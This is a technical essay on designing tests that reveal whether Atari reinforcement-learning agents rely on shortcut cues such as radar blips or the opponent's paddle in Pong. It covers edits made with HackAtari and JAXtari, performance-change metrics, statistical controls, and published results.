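Painting over a blip requires knowing where it is on the screen, but not how the game's program works. The tester covers the blip with the radar's background colour before preprocessing the frame. Replacing a colour everywhere is even simpler, but less precise. In Chopper Command, the trucks and enemy aircraft both appear on the radar as white blips, so replacing white would erase both.

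Memory editing changes a game by overwriting values in the console's memory. An Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of memory, and researchers have worked out what many of them do. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool that overwrites chosen bytes at every step or whenever a game restarts, and that can also replace the reward. In the road-crossing game Freeway, for example, writing zero into cells 77 to 86 turns the cars black. The method adds almost no computing time. Its main limit is that a tester can change only what the game keeps in memory. HackAtari can't move the ladders in Kangaroo because they aren't stored there.

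JAXtari avoids this limit because it runs rewritten versions of the games, whose code a tester can change directly. A separate renderer builds each frame from the game's state. Delfosse and colleagues describe two kinds of modification in *JAXtari*. An internal modification replaces part of the game's code, constants or artwork before the program compiles. A post-step modification changes the state after each step of play. To remove the monkeys from Kangaroo, a tester can replace the routine that controls them with one that does nothing, or set their state to inactive after every step.

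Internal changes are more useful for a radar game because a change to the renderer can move the blip alone, whereas a post-step change to an aircraft's position changes z and so moves its blip too. Replacing artwork could also hide an object without removing it. One of the paper's examples replaces the coconut in Kangaroo with a fireball, and it sets the picture file and the object's physical size separately. An aircraft with a transparent picture and its normal size would be invisible but could still shoot and be shot, provided the game's collision code uses the size rather than the picture.

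An agent tested in JAXtari also has to be trained there, because its developers warn that small differences in implementation prevent agents from transferring directly between their version of a game and the original. Retraining is fast, with a pixel-based PPO agent completing 100 million steps in about half an hour on one graphics processor. Testers should also check which artwork they have. People without a licence for the original games can use replacement pictures, but these are single-colour rectangles, so an agent trained on them never has to learn what a helicopter looks like.

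Editing the object list is the cleanest method for agents that receive one. In Chopper Command, the aircraft and its miniature on the scanner have separate entries, so the tester can delete or move either. HackAtari includes such an edit for Pong, hidden_enemy, which deletes the opponent from the list. It has no effect on pixel agents, because the paddle stays on the screen. The tester also has to find out what the network receives in place of a deleted entry. If it receives a pair of zeros, it may respond as if the object were in the corner of the screen.

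### How lazy_enemy works

HackAtari's best-known conflict test is for Pong, where the height of the opponent's paddle usually shows roughly where the ball is. The lazy_enemy edit breaks this link while the ball is on its way to the agent. In the version that Blüml and colleagues describe, the tool does the following at every step:

1. It reads the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. A positive value means that the ball is moving towards the agent.
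2. If the value is positive, it writes the opponent's previous height back into memory, so the paddle stays where it was.
3. Otherwise it does nothing, and the opponent follows the ball as usual.

The 2024 version computes the ball's direction from its positions at two successive steps, but the effect is the same. The opponent stops after returning the ball and moves again once the agent hits it.

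Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in cells 21 and 50, but only overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle. If a tester writes a new value to cell 50, the change has no effect on the paddle, and the game replaces the value at the next step. A cell that matches an object's position perfectly may therefore be just a copy, and the only way to find out is to change the cell and watch the object.

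The edit leaves the ball and the scoring rules alone, and it takes effect while the agent is deciding where to move. The size of the conflict varies, though, because the paddle stops at about the height where it hit the ball. Their heights match at first and diverge as the ball climbs or falls, so a nearly flat shot creates hardly any conflict. The evidence about what the agent follows therefore comes mainly from steep shots, late in their flight.

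HackAtari's list of options, *Modifications*, includes other edits for the same purpose. With parallel_enemy_after_hit, the opponent copies the agent's movements while the ball approaches. An agent that lined itself up with the opponent's paddle would then always be in line already and have no reason to move. Another option adds random movements to the opponent's play. JAXtari has its own lazy_enemy, along with an opponent that moves at random and one whose paddle sits further forward or back.

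All of these edits are possible because Pong stores the paddle's position in memory separately from the ball's. A radar blip may not have its own stored position, which would explain why HackAtari offers several conflict tests for Pong but none for its radar games.

### The radar and enemy options in Chopper Command

HackAtari's no_radar option for Chopper Command, which "removes the radar content", is close to the indicator removal the design needs. Its no_enemies option, which removes all enemies from the game, is not close to the object removal the design needs.

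With no_radar, the aircraft remain on the main screen, in the game's rules and in the scoring, so it does test how the agent plays with the indicator hidden. But the scanner also shows the trucks, so an agent that uses it to stay near the convoy loses that information along with the enemies' blips.

By contrast, no_enemies removes the aircraft from the game instead of hiding them from the agent. The object-hidden condition requires an aircraft that is invisible on the main screen but still flies, shoots, earns points when hit, and appears on the scanner. With no_enemies, the scanner has no aircraft to show and the agent has nothing to aim at. The documentation doesn't specify whether any blips stay on the scanner. Any that do would be false alarms, which might be interesting to test but would answer a different question.

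In Freeway, the same tool can hide the cars without deleting them, and a separate option both hides and disables them. Chopper Command has an option that makes the player's helicopter invisible, but none meant to do this for the enemies. The color_black option might come close. According to HackAtari, it turns both the background and the enemies black, so if the two blacks match, the enemy aircraft would be invisible but still in the game. Because the option also repaints the whole background, a tester would have to compare the result with another background colour against which the aircraft remain visible, and check what happens to the scanner.

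RoboTank has more of the needed modifications. HackAtari can hide the object by forcing permanent fog or damaging the tank's vision sensor, and it can remove the indicator by disabling the radar. Combining fog with no radar hides both. Fog and sensor damage also occur in the normal game, so the agent has probably seen such images in training. For BattleZone, the only option is no_radar. JAXtari includes neither game. It includes Chopper Command but lists no modifications for it.

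### What else an edit can change

The problem with no_enemies is general, because deleting an enemy usually deletes its reward and its danger as well. With no aircraft to shoot, an agent's score in Chopper Command would collapse however well it recognised them. When Blüml and colleagues removed the enemies from the submarine game Seaquest, a random player's score fell from 70 to 0. In the 2024 work, even agents trained in the enemy-free version failed to learn, because the only points left came from rescuing six divers. The deletion is also incomplete, since stray projectiles still sometimes appear and kill the player, and HackAtari's developers report that they have found no fix.

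Blüml and colleagues use changes that make a game easier or leave it about as hard for people, because a lower score in a harder game may only reflect the added difficulty. The lazy_enemy edit meets this standard. Removing a radar makes the game harder for any player by taking away useful information, so a lower score under no_radar is weak evidence of a fault.

Much of the lost information concerns objects off the screen. A Chopper Command agent might use the scanner only to find distant aircraft and aim entirely by the main screen once they are in view, as the manual recommends. With no_radar, it would find fewer targets and score less. To test what the agent aims by, the tester should compare frames in which the aircraft is visible both on the main screen and in the shrunken frame that the network receives. For whole games, a better edit would clear only the part of the scanner that covers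 the area shown on the main screen and leave the distant blips in place.

A network that has always seen a radar may react badly to a black rectangle in its place, whether or not it ever used the blips. The fill should therefore look like something from training, such as the scanner's own background with no enemy nearby. Blanking an unimportant area of the same size provides a control. If that disturbs the agent just as much, the disturbance doesn't come from losing the blip. The control is especially useful when an agent fails both removals, because a policy that needs both sources and a policy that can't cope with any unfamiliar picture give the same results on those two tests.

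A similar problem arises in conflict tests if the displaced blip marks a location outside the main screen's view, because the agent could reasonably treat it as a second aircraft. The blip should mark an empty location within view, where the main screen contradicts it.

The tester also has to edit every raw frame that contributes to the agent's four-frame stack. A blip deleted from only the newest frame remains in the other three. Standard preprocessing takes the brighter value of each pixel across two successive raw frames, so a white blip painted out of one reappears if it is still in the other. With stacked frames taken four raw frames apart, the stack covers about a quarter of a second, and an agent without a recurrent network can't remember a blip for longer than that. An agent with a recurrent network can, so the edit has to begin well before the decision.

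Some modifications alter the task so much that a comparison with the original game means little. The JAXtari paper says this about its own tool and recommends labelling each modification by whether it changes the appearance, dynamics, reward or difficulty.

### Checking an edit

An edit to the game's appearance should pass a replay test. The tester records the actions from one game and plays them back twice from the same saved state, once with the edit and once without. Because the recorded actions don't depend on the picture, the points, deaths and enemy movements should be identical at every step. If they differ, the edit has changed the game itself. Both runs need the same random events. This is straightforward in JAXtari because the saved state includes the source of randomness. In the original games, the tester has to switch off "sticky actions", a common setting that randomly repeats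 the previous action, or fix its random sequence.

The replay also produces pairs of frames that should differ only where the tester intended. These are best compared at full size and again after preprocessing. A difference outside the intended region means the edit affected something else. If the preprocessed frames are identical, the agent never received the change.

Edits like lazy_enemy will fail the replay test because they are supposed to change how an opponent moves. For these, the tester can check that the memory cells for the other objects still behave normally, and play the altered game for a few minutes in HackAtari's mode for human players. Someone playing the game will quickly notice problems that could be missed in a list of numbers, such as a flickering paddle or an invisible bullet.

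### A test plan for Chopper Command

The following plan tests whether pixel agents trained on the original Chopper Command rely on an aircraft or on its blip when the aircraft is in plain view. It starts with single decisions, where the tester controls everything, and then moves on to whole games.

1. Train several agents that differ only in their random seed, and save states from their own play. Keep states with exactly one aircraft on the main screen, clearly to the left or right of the helicopter, whose picture and blip both survive preprocessing.
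2. For each state, make versions with the aircraft hidden, its blip hidden, and both hidden. Paint each with the background that belongs there, in every frame of the stack.
3. Make a version with the blip on the other side of the player's dot, at about the same distance. Shift it by the same amount in every frame. A mirror image would reverse its direction of travel. If the helicopter is near the middle of the screen, an aircraft in view lies within about a tenth of the scanner's width from the dot, which is at most eight pixels in the shrunken frame, so there is little room for error.
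4. Make one version with only the aircraft on the other side, and one with both the aircraft and the blip there. The second has no conflict and shows whether the agent's choice depends on the enemy's position at all. If an agent does the same thing wherever the enemy is, its behaviour in these states can't reveal which source it uses.
5. Blank an empty patch of sky and an empty patch of scanner, each the same size as the thing hidden in step 2.
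6. Write down what each of the four policies would do in every version. Then run the frozen agents and record whether they choose an action that goes left, right or neither. For PPO, add up the probabilities of the actions in each group. For DQN, record the action with the highest estimated value.
7. Play whole games with the unaltered screen, with no_radar, and with only the overlapping part of the scanner cleared. Thirty games per agent and version would match the number that Blüml and colleagues used. Record hits on visible aircraft as well as the score, from which the tester can calculate the performance change.

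Only some of these edits exist already:

| Change | Already available | Still to write |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft hidden | Possibly color_black, after checking | Painting over the aircraft at the position given by OCAtari |
| Whole scanner cleared | no_radar | Nothing |
| One blip hidden, or the overlapping part cleared | None | Painting over a small part of the scanner |
| Blip or aircraft moved | None | Erasing it and redrawing it elsewhere |
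| Empty patches blanked | None | Painting over the chosen patch |

One painting routine can make all of the missing edits by filling a region or copying it elsewhere. Matching each aircraft to its blip is harder, so step 1 keeps only states with a single aircraft in view. Even in those states, the scanner may show several more enemies further away.

To keep the scanner and the main screen in conflict throughout whole games, it would probably be easier to train new agents in JAXtari and write an internal modification of the renderer. The modification would shift the scanner blips of aircraft that are on the main screen and leave all other blips unchanged. The aircraft would keep their true positions, so an agent that aimed by the main screen would keep scoring, and one that aimed by the scanner would miss.

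## Measuring the effect and ruling out other explanations

The plan for Chopper Command is to measure scores over whole games and actions on single frames. Scores are easy to collect and compare, but an agent can lose points for many reasons unrelated to the radar, so its actions are better evidence of the cause.

### Performance change

Blüml and colleagues summarise the effect of a modification as the performance change,

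$$PC = \frac{(M_{\text{mod}} - R_{\text{mod}}) - (M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}|},$$

where M is the player's score and R is a random player's score, each in the modified and the original game. At 0, the player's lead over a random player is the same in both versions. At −100% the lead has gone, and at +100% it has doubled.

The formula works for people as well as agents. These scores come from non-expert players the same team recruited to check how hard its modifications were.

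| Game and modification | Original score | Modified score | Random player, original | Random player, modified | Performance change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, stopped cars | 17.74 | 35.83 | 0 | 0.53 | +99% |
| Pong, lazy opponent | −15.19 | −12.2 | −20.62 | −20.62 | +55% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 996.9 | 673.6 | 243.75 | 201.88 | −37% |

In Freeway, for example, the lead over a random player grew from 17.74 to 35.30, and the difference of 17.56 is 99% of 17.74.

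Subtracting the random score matters because a score of zero rarely corresponds to no skill. A Pong player making random moves loses by about 20.62 points, so people who lost by 15.19 were 5.43 points better than random. Against the lazy opponent, their lead over random play was 8.42 points, which is 55% more. Comparing the raw scores would give an improvement of only 20%.

The random player also has to play each version separately, because a modification can change how many points come by luck. In one variant of Asterix, a random player's score rises from 218.75 to 2,062.50. i-DQN, an agent related to DQN, scored 4,017 in the original and 6,269 in the variant. Its raw score rose 56%, but its performance change, which accounts for the random player's score in each version, is only +11%.

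The absolute value in the denominator keeps the sign of the result correct when players start out worse than random. People averaged −2.75 in Boxing, where a random player scored 1.50. When the tool recoloured their boxer, the gap narrowed from 4.25 points to 1.99, which the formula gives as an improvement of 53%.

The measure has some weaknesses. If a player is barely better than random, a change of a few points becomes a huge percentage. A ceiling on the score limits gains but not losses. A Pong agent that wins by 19 points can improve by at most 2, or about 5%, so it could never match the beginners' +55%. Subtracting a random player's score corrects only for changes in the points that come by luck, so it doesn't correct for a modification that removes points only a skilled player could earn.

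### Several agents as well as several games

A tester who trains one agent and plays it for 1,000 games learns a lot about that agent and little about the next one trained in the same way. With S agents playing E games each, the variance of the average result is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{agent}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{game}}^2}{S \times E},$$

where the two σ terms are the spread between agents and the spread between one agent's games. Extra games reduce only the second term. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the spread is 0.3 between agents and 0.6 between games. Three agents playing ten games each give a standard error of 0.20. Raising this to 1,000 games each only reduces it to 0.17, whereas ten agents playing three games each give 0.14.

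Testing whether the effect holds across agents requires several training seeds, because a new evaluation seed changes the game's random events but leaves the agent the same. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that using one fixed training seed leaves open whether the result would hold with other seeds.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends summarising results with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest, so that a few exceptional runs don't dominate. In an invented example, eight agents' performance changes by −95%, −90%, −88%, −85%, −80%, −75%, −10% and +5%. The ordinary mean is about −65%, although six of the eight agents had drops of at least 75%. The interquartile mean averages the middle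 four results and gives −82%, which fairly describes a typical agent.

But the interquartile mean also leaves out the two agents whose performance hardly fell. Agents that differ only in their random seed can learn to follow different cues, so these two may have learned to follow the object instead of the indicator. A tester looking for shortcuts should therefore report every agent's result alongside the interquartile mean.

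Bootstrapping gives an interval around the summary. The tester draws S agents at random from the S that were trained, allowing repeats, and recalculates the performance change. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the summary covers several games, the tester draws separately within each game, a method called stratified bootstrapping. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) used 50,000 of these resamples, with three runs in each of 56 Atari games.

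Three runs are too few for a reliable bootstrap confidence interval. Agarwal and colleagues checked such intervals against results from 200 runs and found them too narrow with three runs and reliable with about ten. But they pooled 26 games, and a tester studying one radar game has much less data. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a worked example with DQN on one small task that needed about 20 runs for accurate bootstrap intervals.

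The 95% intervals for human scores in Freeway were 12 to 22 in the original and 32 to 39 with stopped cars. In Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, the intervals for the two versions overlap. This overlap doesn't rule out a change, because the same people played both versions and the interval should therefore be calculated from each person's difference in score. Without that interval, the +55% and −37% are only rough estimates.

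Pairing can go further if the game allows it. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, studied SpireZero, an agent for the card game Slay the Spire 2, as the game's developers released updates. A seed fixes each game, so the agent could play the same games before and after a rule change. The test then uses only the games whose outcome differed:

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}},$$

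where b is the number of games the agent won only under the old rules and c the number it won only under the new ones. If b were 20 and c were 5, z would be 3, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. For scores instead of wins, the tester can take the difference within each pair.

### What a drop establishes by itself

Suppose ten agents all lose most of their score under no_radar, and the interval is narrow. The tester then knows that their scores depend on something the edit changed, and that a high score in the original game doesn't predict a high score in this variant. This is enough reason not to use these agents anywhere the radar might fail.

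The drop doesn't show that the agents aimed by the blips, ignored the aircraft on the main screen, or would have been misled by a misplaced blip. When an agent fails in a variant that is no harder for people, Blüml and colleagues take this as a sign of a flawed rule, but that addresses only one of the rival explanations. They also acknowledge that their variants have no common scale of difficulty, which makes the size of a drop hard to interpret.

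### Measuring actions instead of scores

A more direct measure compares what the agent does in two versions of the same frame. For a policy that outputs probabilities, such as one trained by PPO, a convenient measure is the total variation distance,

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \left| \pi(a \mid o) - \pi(a \mid o') \right|,$$

where o is the original observation and o′ the edited one. It is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 1 if the two versions lead to entirely different actions. For example, suppose an agent goes left with probability 0.8, right with 0.1 and neither with 0.1, and moving the blip changes these to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Then D is 0.6. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses another common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for the same purpose. It has no upper limit and can become very large when an action that was likely becomes almost impossible,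 so averages over many frames are harder to read.

For DQN, the tester can count how often the preferred action changes, but the count depends on how the tester groups the actions. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) removed a blue car from a frame of Enduro, and the agent switched from moving left to accelerating while moving left. That counts as a change if the tester treats each of the game's actions as separate, but not if the tester groups them by steering direction.

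It is also hard to tell whether a raw change in action probabilities is large or small. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) studied driving models that write out their reasoning before they plan a path. They changed the meaning of the written reasoning and measured how far the path moved. They then subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase that kept the meaning, and compared the effects with that of blanking the cameras. Changing the meaning had little effect by that standard.

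The same calculation works for a radar. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that deleting the blip gives an average D of 0.40, an irrelevant edit of the same size gives 0.05, and hiding both the aircraft and the blip gives 0.70. The effect of the blip is then (0.40 − 0.05)/0.70 = 0.5, or half the effect of hiding both.

AlphaDefect, another Slay the Spire 2 agent, receives two redundant inputs, the game's own on-screen signal that a card's condition has been met and a preview of what each action would do. Wang and colleagues altered these inputs one at a time and found that the agent's decision to play the card followed the on-screen signal, although its developers had specially engineered the preview. Win rates alone could not have revealed which input the decision followed.

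### Reading a weight from a conflict test

If the agent's aim has a position, a conflict test can measure how much it depends on the indicator. While the object stays still, the tester moves the indicator and calculates

$$w = \frac{\text{change in the agent's aim}}{\text{change in the position that the indicator shows}}.$$

In an invented example, a tester moves a blip 20 pixels to the right and the agent's aim moves 17 pixels to the right, so the indicator's weight is 17/20 = 0.85. Both distances must use the same scale, because a blip on Chopper Command's small-scale scanner moves only a few pixels to show a shift of 20 pixels on the main screen.

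Next, the tester leaves the blip alone and moves the object by 20 pixels. If the aim moves 3 pixels, the object's weight is 0.15 and the two weights add up to 1. If the sum is much less than 1, the agent is partly following a habit or a cue that the tester hasn't found.

The tester has to infer where an Atari agent is aiming. One way is to let the agent play on for a few steps with the conflict in place and record where it lines up. Another is to find the displacement at which its decision flips, as in the linear example. In that example, the indicator had nine times the object's weight, so w = 0.9.

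A single average can be misleading. An agent whose aim moves 17 pixels on average might aim between the blip and the object every time, or it might follow the blip completely in 85% of frames and ignore it in the rest. Plotting the individual results would show which. The tester should also try several distances, because an agent may follow a blip that is slightly wrong but ignore one that is far from the object.

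### Rival explanations and their controls

Four other explanations can account for a drop in score after an edit to the indicator. They predict different results in the controls, assuming that the object stays visible throughout:

| Explanation | Agent trained on the variant | Irrelevant edit of equal size | Aim when the blip moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the indicator | Scores well | Little effect | Moves with the blip |
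| The game became harder | Also scores lower | Little effect | Stays on the object |
| The image became unfamiliar | Scores well | Similar drop | Erratic |
| The best strategy changed | Scores well, but plays differently | Little effect | Stays on the object |
| The agent is fragile in general | Scores well | Drops after many small changes | Erratic |

More than one explanation can apply to the same agent, so real results may be less tidy.

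An agent may do worse in a modified game because the game became harder, and human players are one control for this. People did better with stopped cars in Freeway, so difficulty is a poor explanation if an agent does worse there. They did worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, so an agent's drop in that variant is weaker evidence of shortcut reliance. The comparison isn't exact, because people keep learning as they play the new version and the frozen agent doesn't. People may also have got tired, which Blüml and colleagues suggest as a reason for the Ms. Pac-Man result.

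The other control is an agent trained on the variant, whose score shows how many points an agent can still earn there. Suppose the original agent outscores a random player by 10,000 points in the original game and by 4,000 without the radar, while an agent trained without the radar outscores the random player by 7,000. Of the 6,000 points lost, about 3,000 are due to the game being harder and the other 3,000 to what the original agent had learned.

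Training this agent from scratch is better than continuing to train the old one, because habits from earlier training can make a variant look harder than it is. For example, SpireZero stopped choosing one card after an update weakened it. When Wang and colleagues restored the card's original rule, SpireZero declined the card all 156 times it was offered, and needed hundreds of millions of further decisions to recover even half of its earlier preference.

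**The image became unfamiliar.** *ActGaze* (2026) notes that masking or blurring can produce images unlike those seen in training. The tester therefore needs to compare the effect with that of an irrelevant edit of equal size. *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (2025) compared masking the important part of an image with masking random regions at least 5% away from it, though it tested multimodal language models, not game agents. *VLA-Trace* (2026) separately masked the target, the robot's gripper, the robot's body and the background.

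The control edit has to change the picture. Painting black over an empty, black part of the radar changes no pixels, so it can't show how the agent reacts to a disturbance. Deleting something visible but irrelevant, such as a score digit, is a better control for deleting a blip.

It also helps to try several ways of filling the gap left by a removed object. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) tried three methods of painting out objects for its robot policies and found that the choice made little difference. If the choice makes a large difference to a game agent, the fill is probably contributing to the measured effect. Removal can also leave traces. Manalu and colleagues discarded edited driving scenes in which, for example, a vehicle was gone but the red glare of its taillights remained. Similarly, a hidden aircraft in Chopper Command might reveal its position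 when it fires.

The conflict test is the strongest evidence against this explanation. An unfamiliar picture could make an agent's aim erratic, but there is no reason it should shift the aim 17 pixels in the same direction as the blip, or reverse the shift when the blip moves the other way.

**A modified game may have a different best strategy.** In one variant of Bank Heist, police cars chase the player constantly but each robbery earns more. An agent could see everything correctly and still fail because its old plan no longer works. The same could happen in Chopper Command without a radar, where waiting for aircraft might work better than looking for them.

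One control is to test the agent on single frames in which the right action is the same in both versions, such as shooting at an aircraft directly ahead. Another is to check whether one policy can do well in both versions. In a similar check, SpireZero adapted to an update and still played the old version as well as an agent trained only on that version. But a policy trained on both versions of a radar game might use the radar's absence as a cue to switch strategies, so the single-frame test is more informative.

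**The agent is fragile in general.** *Physical Atari (2026)* trained agents to play six Atari games through a robot, then tested the same policies on another robot of the same design. They did worse in all six games, even though nobody had removed an indicator. In Pong, even a tiny timing mismatch was very damaging. In simulation, when HackAtari moved the shields in Space Invaders by a single pixel, DQN's performance fell by 70%, while PPO's rose slightly.

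As a control, researchers can test the same agent on each of several small changes unrelated to the indicator. If removing the radar lowers the agent's score by 60%, and slightly changing the background colour lowers it by about as much, the radar result is weak evidence that the agent relies on the radar. If the other changes lower the score by only 5%, the radar result is much stronger evidence.

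An edit like no_radar removes several kinds of blip at once, so restoring them one at a time can show which matters. Wang and colleagues did this with 78 changes from one Slay the Spire 2 update and found that restoring a single card recovered all 10 percentage points that one agent had lost. The summed effects of single changes also predicted the damage from random halves of the update (r = 0.98).

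If the agent in a radar game can switch between sources, the effects of restoring each blip separately may not add up to the effect of restoring them together, so testers should do both.

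## What tests have found in Pong and in games with a radar

The clearest case of an agent following an indicator comes from Pong, which has no radar. Researchers have hidden the indicator, put it in conflict with the ball, and read one agent's rule from a decision tree. Tools exist for testing agents with a radar removed from the game, but the papers that introduced these tools include no scores from such a test.

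### A paddle that shows where the ball is

In Pong, two paddles on opposite sides of the screen hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other one misses. The game ends when one player reaches 21 points. Researchers report the agent's points minus the opponent's, so results range from −21, when the agent loses every point, to 21, when it wins every point. The computer moves the opponent's paddle down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it, even while the ball is travelling towards the agent.

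*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports a correlation of 99.6% between the two heights in random play. A rough calculation shows how useful this is. The agent's paddle can move over a range of 156 pixels. If the ball's height were spread evenly over the same range, its standard deviation would be about 45 pixels, and an estimate based only on the opponent's height would typically be off by

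$$45 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.996^2} \approx 4 \text{ pixels}.$$

The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it extends 8 pixels above and below its centre, which is twice the typical error. If the errors are roughly normal, an agent that centred its paddle on the estimated height would return about 95% of balls without using the ball's position. It would probably do worse on steep shots, because the opponent follows the ball with a small delay.

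### How a decision tree exposed the rule

The researchers trained two kinds of agent on the ordinary game. Both learned with PPO for 20 million frames, with three random seeds each. The pixel agents used a standard convolutional network on the screen image. The symbolic agents, called SCoBots (short for successive concept bottleneck agents), chose their actions in stages that a person can inspect:

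1. An object extractor lists the ball and both paddles, with their current and previous positions, sizes and colours.
2. Fixed formulas turn this list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects.
3. A small neural network, trained with PPO, picks an action from these properties and relations.
4. An algorithm called VIPER replaces the network with a decision tree that imitates its choices.

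The pixel agents averaged 16.4 and the symbolic agents 17.2, both above the human reference score of 14.6. A random player loses by 20.7 points. Neither the scores nor the pixel agents' attribution maps, which highlighted the ball and both paddles, gave any sign of a problem.

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, so anyone can follow how it reached that choice. In a skiing game, one SCoBot turned right because its horizontal distance to the left flag was more than 15 pixels, which is a sensible reason. In Pong, the decision path depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then examined the opponent and noticed that it follows the ball.

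*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* suggested in 2021 that agents in a custom version of Pong used the opponent's paddle to help locate the ball, although later work describes this behaviour as previously unknown.

The tree is direct evidence about the symbolic agent, because the tree is the policy that plays, but it is weaker evidence about the network it imitates. The heights of the paddle and the ball are so closely correlated that testing either one reproduces the network's choices almost equally well, so the fitting algorithm could pick the paddle even if the network used the ball. The tree also can't show what the pixel agents do, since they learned separately from images.

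It isn't clear why the symbolic agents followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The researchers point out that the ball flickers, which could make the paddle a more reliable signal. This seems a better explanation for pixel agents, because the SCoBots got their positions from the console's memory, where flicker in the picture shouldn't matter. Simplicity doesn't explain it, because matching the ball's height takes one comparison, just as matching the paddle's does.

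### Hiding and freezing the opponent

The researchers tested the rule by having the trained agents play against an opponent that was invisible but still returned the ball. Both the pixel agents and the symbolic agents fell to about the level of a random player, which loses almost every point. DQN agents had similar drops. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the failure with a single game state in which a PPO agent chose the correct action when it could see the opponent, but moved down and missed the ball when the opponent was hidden.

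The second test used the lazy_enemy edit, which freezes the opponent while the ball approaches the agent. In the HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on the original game for 10 million frames. These agents scored 16.0 in the original game and −12.6 against the frozen opponent, a performance change of about −80%. PPO agents trained against the frozen opponent from the start scored 18.1, so the altered game is no harder to learn.

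Blüml and colleagues later ran the same test on more algorithms, mostly with agents trained for 200 million frames. M-DQN and i-DQN are modified versions of DQN. C51 predicts the distribution of future rewards instead of their average, and IMPALA is designed for training on many machines at once. The two masked agents learned with PPO for 40 million frames from images that showed only the detected objects. The performance changes below are calculated from the rounded scores and a random player's score of −20.62 in both versions.

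| Agent | Original game | Opponent frozen | Performance change |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| PPO with object masks | 18 | 12 | −16% |
| PPO with binary masks | 19 | 12 | −18% |

A PPO agent that wins a game by 18 points concedes about 3. When it loses by 15, it concedes 21 and scores about 6.

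TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts* uses Pong as its first example, but "consistently" is too strong for its Pong scores. When the opponent was frozen, three of the eight agents lost less than a fifth of their lead over a random player. IMPALA's 95% intervals overlap, at 7 to 11 in the original game and 1 to 10 with the opponent frozen. IMPALA also played the original game only half as well as most of the other agents.

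Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting data and updating its policy may explain its robustness, but they didn't test this. A difference in networks may not be the reason, because their appendix describes an IMPALA-style network for the PPO agents too, although the main text describes the standard one.

Removing the background still leaves the opponent's paddle in view, so the masked agents could have followed it, but they mostly didn't. One possible reason is that a network can detect a ball more easily on an empty background. But the SCoBots followed the paddle even though they had the ball's exact position, so making the object easy to detect isn't always enough to prevent this. The masked agents also had much less training than the pixel-based PPO agents, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

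### What the two tests establish together

An agent that could play from the ball alone would have passed the first test, so the agents that failed either used only the paddle or needed both the paddle and the ball. Hiding the ball while leaving the opponent visible would help distinguish these two cases, but none of the papers reports that test.

Against the frozen opponent, DQN and PPO still finished between 5 and 6 points ahead of a random player. They could have gained this whole lead without using the ball, because on nearly flat shots the frozen paddle still shows roughly where the ball will arrive. An agent that only copied the paddle would return those shots.

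The two tests also compensate for each other's weaknesses. Without the opponent, the screen is unlike anything the pixel agents saw in training, and that alone could disrupt their play. When the opponent is frozen, every object looks normal and only the combination of positions is new. But the papers don't report a control test with an irrelevant edit to Pong, such as hiding a score digit.

Hiding the opponent may itself have created a conflict for the symbolic agents. If the program replaced the missing position with zeros, the tree calculated the distance to a nonexistent paddle fixed at the top of the screen.

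The published results are scores, so they show that agents depend on the opponent's behaviour but not how much the agents rely on the opponent's paddle relative to the ball. A tester could measure this by recording the heights of both paddles and the ball whenever a steep shot reaches the agent.

### Is the opponent's position legitimate information?

A good player watches the opponent in order to hit the ball out of reach. Perhaps the agents used the opponent's paddle this way, in which case hiding it removed information that any player should use.

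Aiming matters in Pong. A ball that hits the middle of the agent's paddle leaves on a flat path, and the opponent returns it easily. To produce a steep shot, the agent has to hit the ball with the 3 pixels at either end of its paddle.

Freezing the opponent's paddle addresses most of the objection that agents may use it only to aim their shots away from it. With the paddle frozen, the scores of DQN, M-DQN, i-DQN and PPO fell by 33 to 37 points. An agent that used the paddle only for aiming should have done about as well as before, or better, because the paddle stayed visible and should have been easier to aim away from when it didn't move.

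The opponent's position seems to add little to an agent's score. When the researchers removed the opponent from the SCoBots' object list and trained new agents, these averaged 17.5 in the original game, compared with 17.2 for agents with the full list. The new agents could also play against the invisible opponent. They won by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach wherever it stood. However, the researchers also removed other information, such as colours, which may have made learning easier and hidden a small loss from removing the opponent.

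The scores do leave one loophole, because an agent that aims badly has to play longer rallies, and each extra shot is another chance to miss. Suppose an agent misses 2% of the balls that reach it, and 10% of its returns beat the opponent. Its chance of winning a point is

$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.10}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.10} \approx 83\%.$$

If only 0.5% of the agent's returns beat the opponent, the same formula gives it about 20% of the points. It would go from winning by about 17 points to losing by about 16, while still returning 98% of balls. The inputs are invented, but the resulting scores are very close to the real ones.

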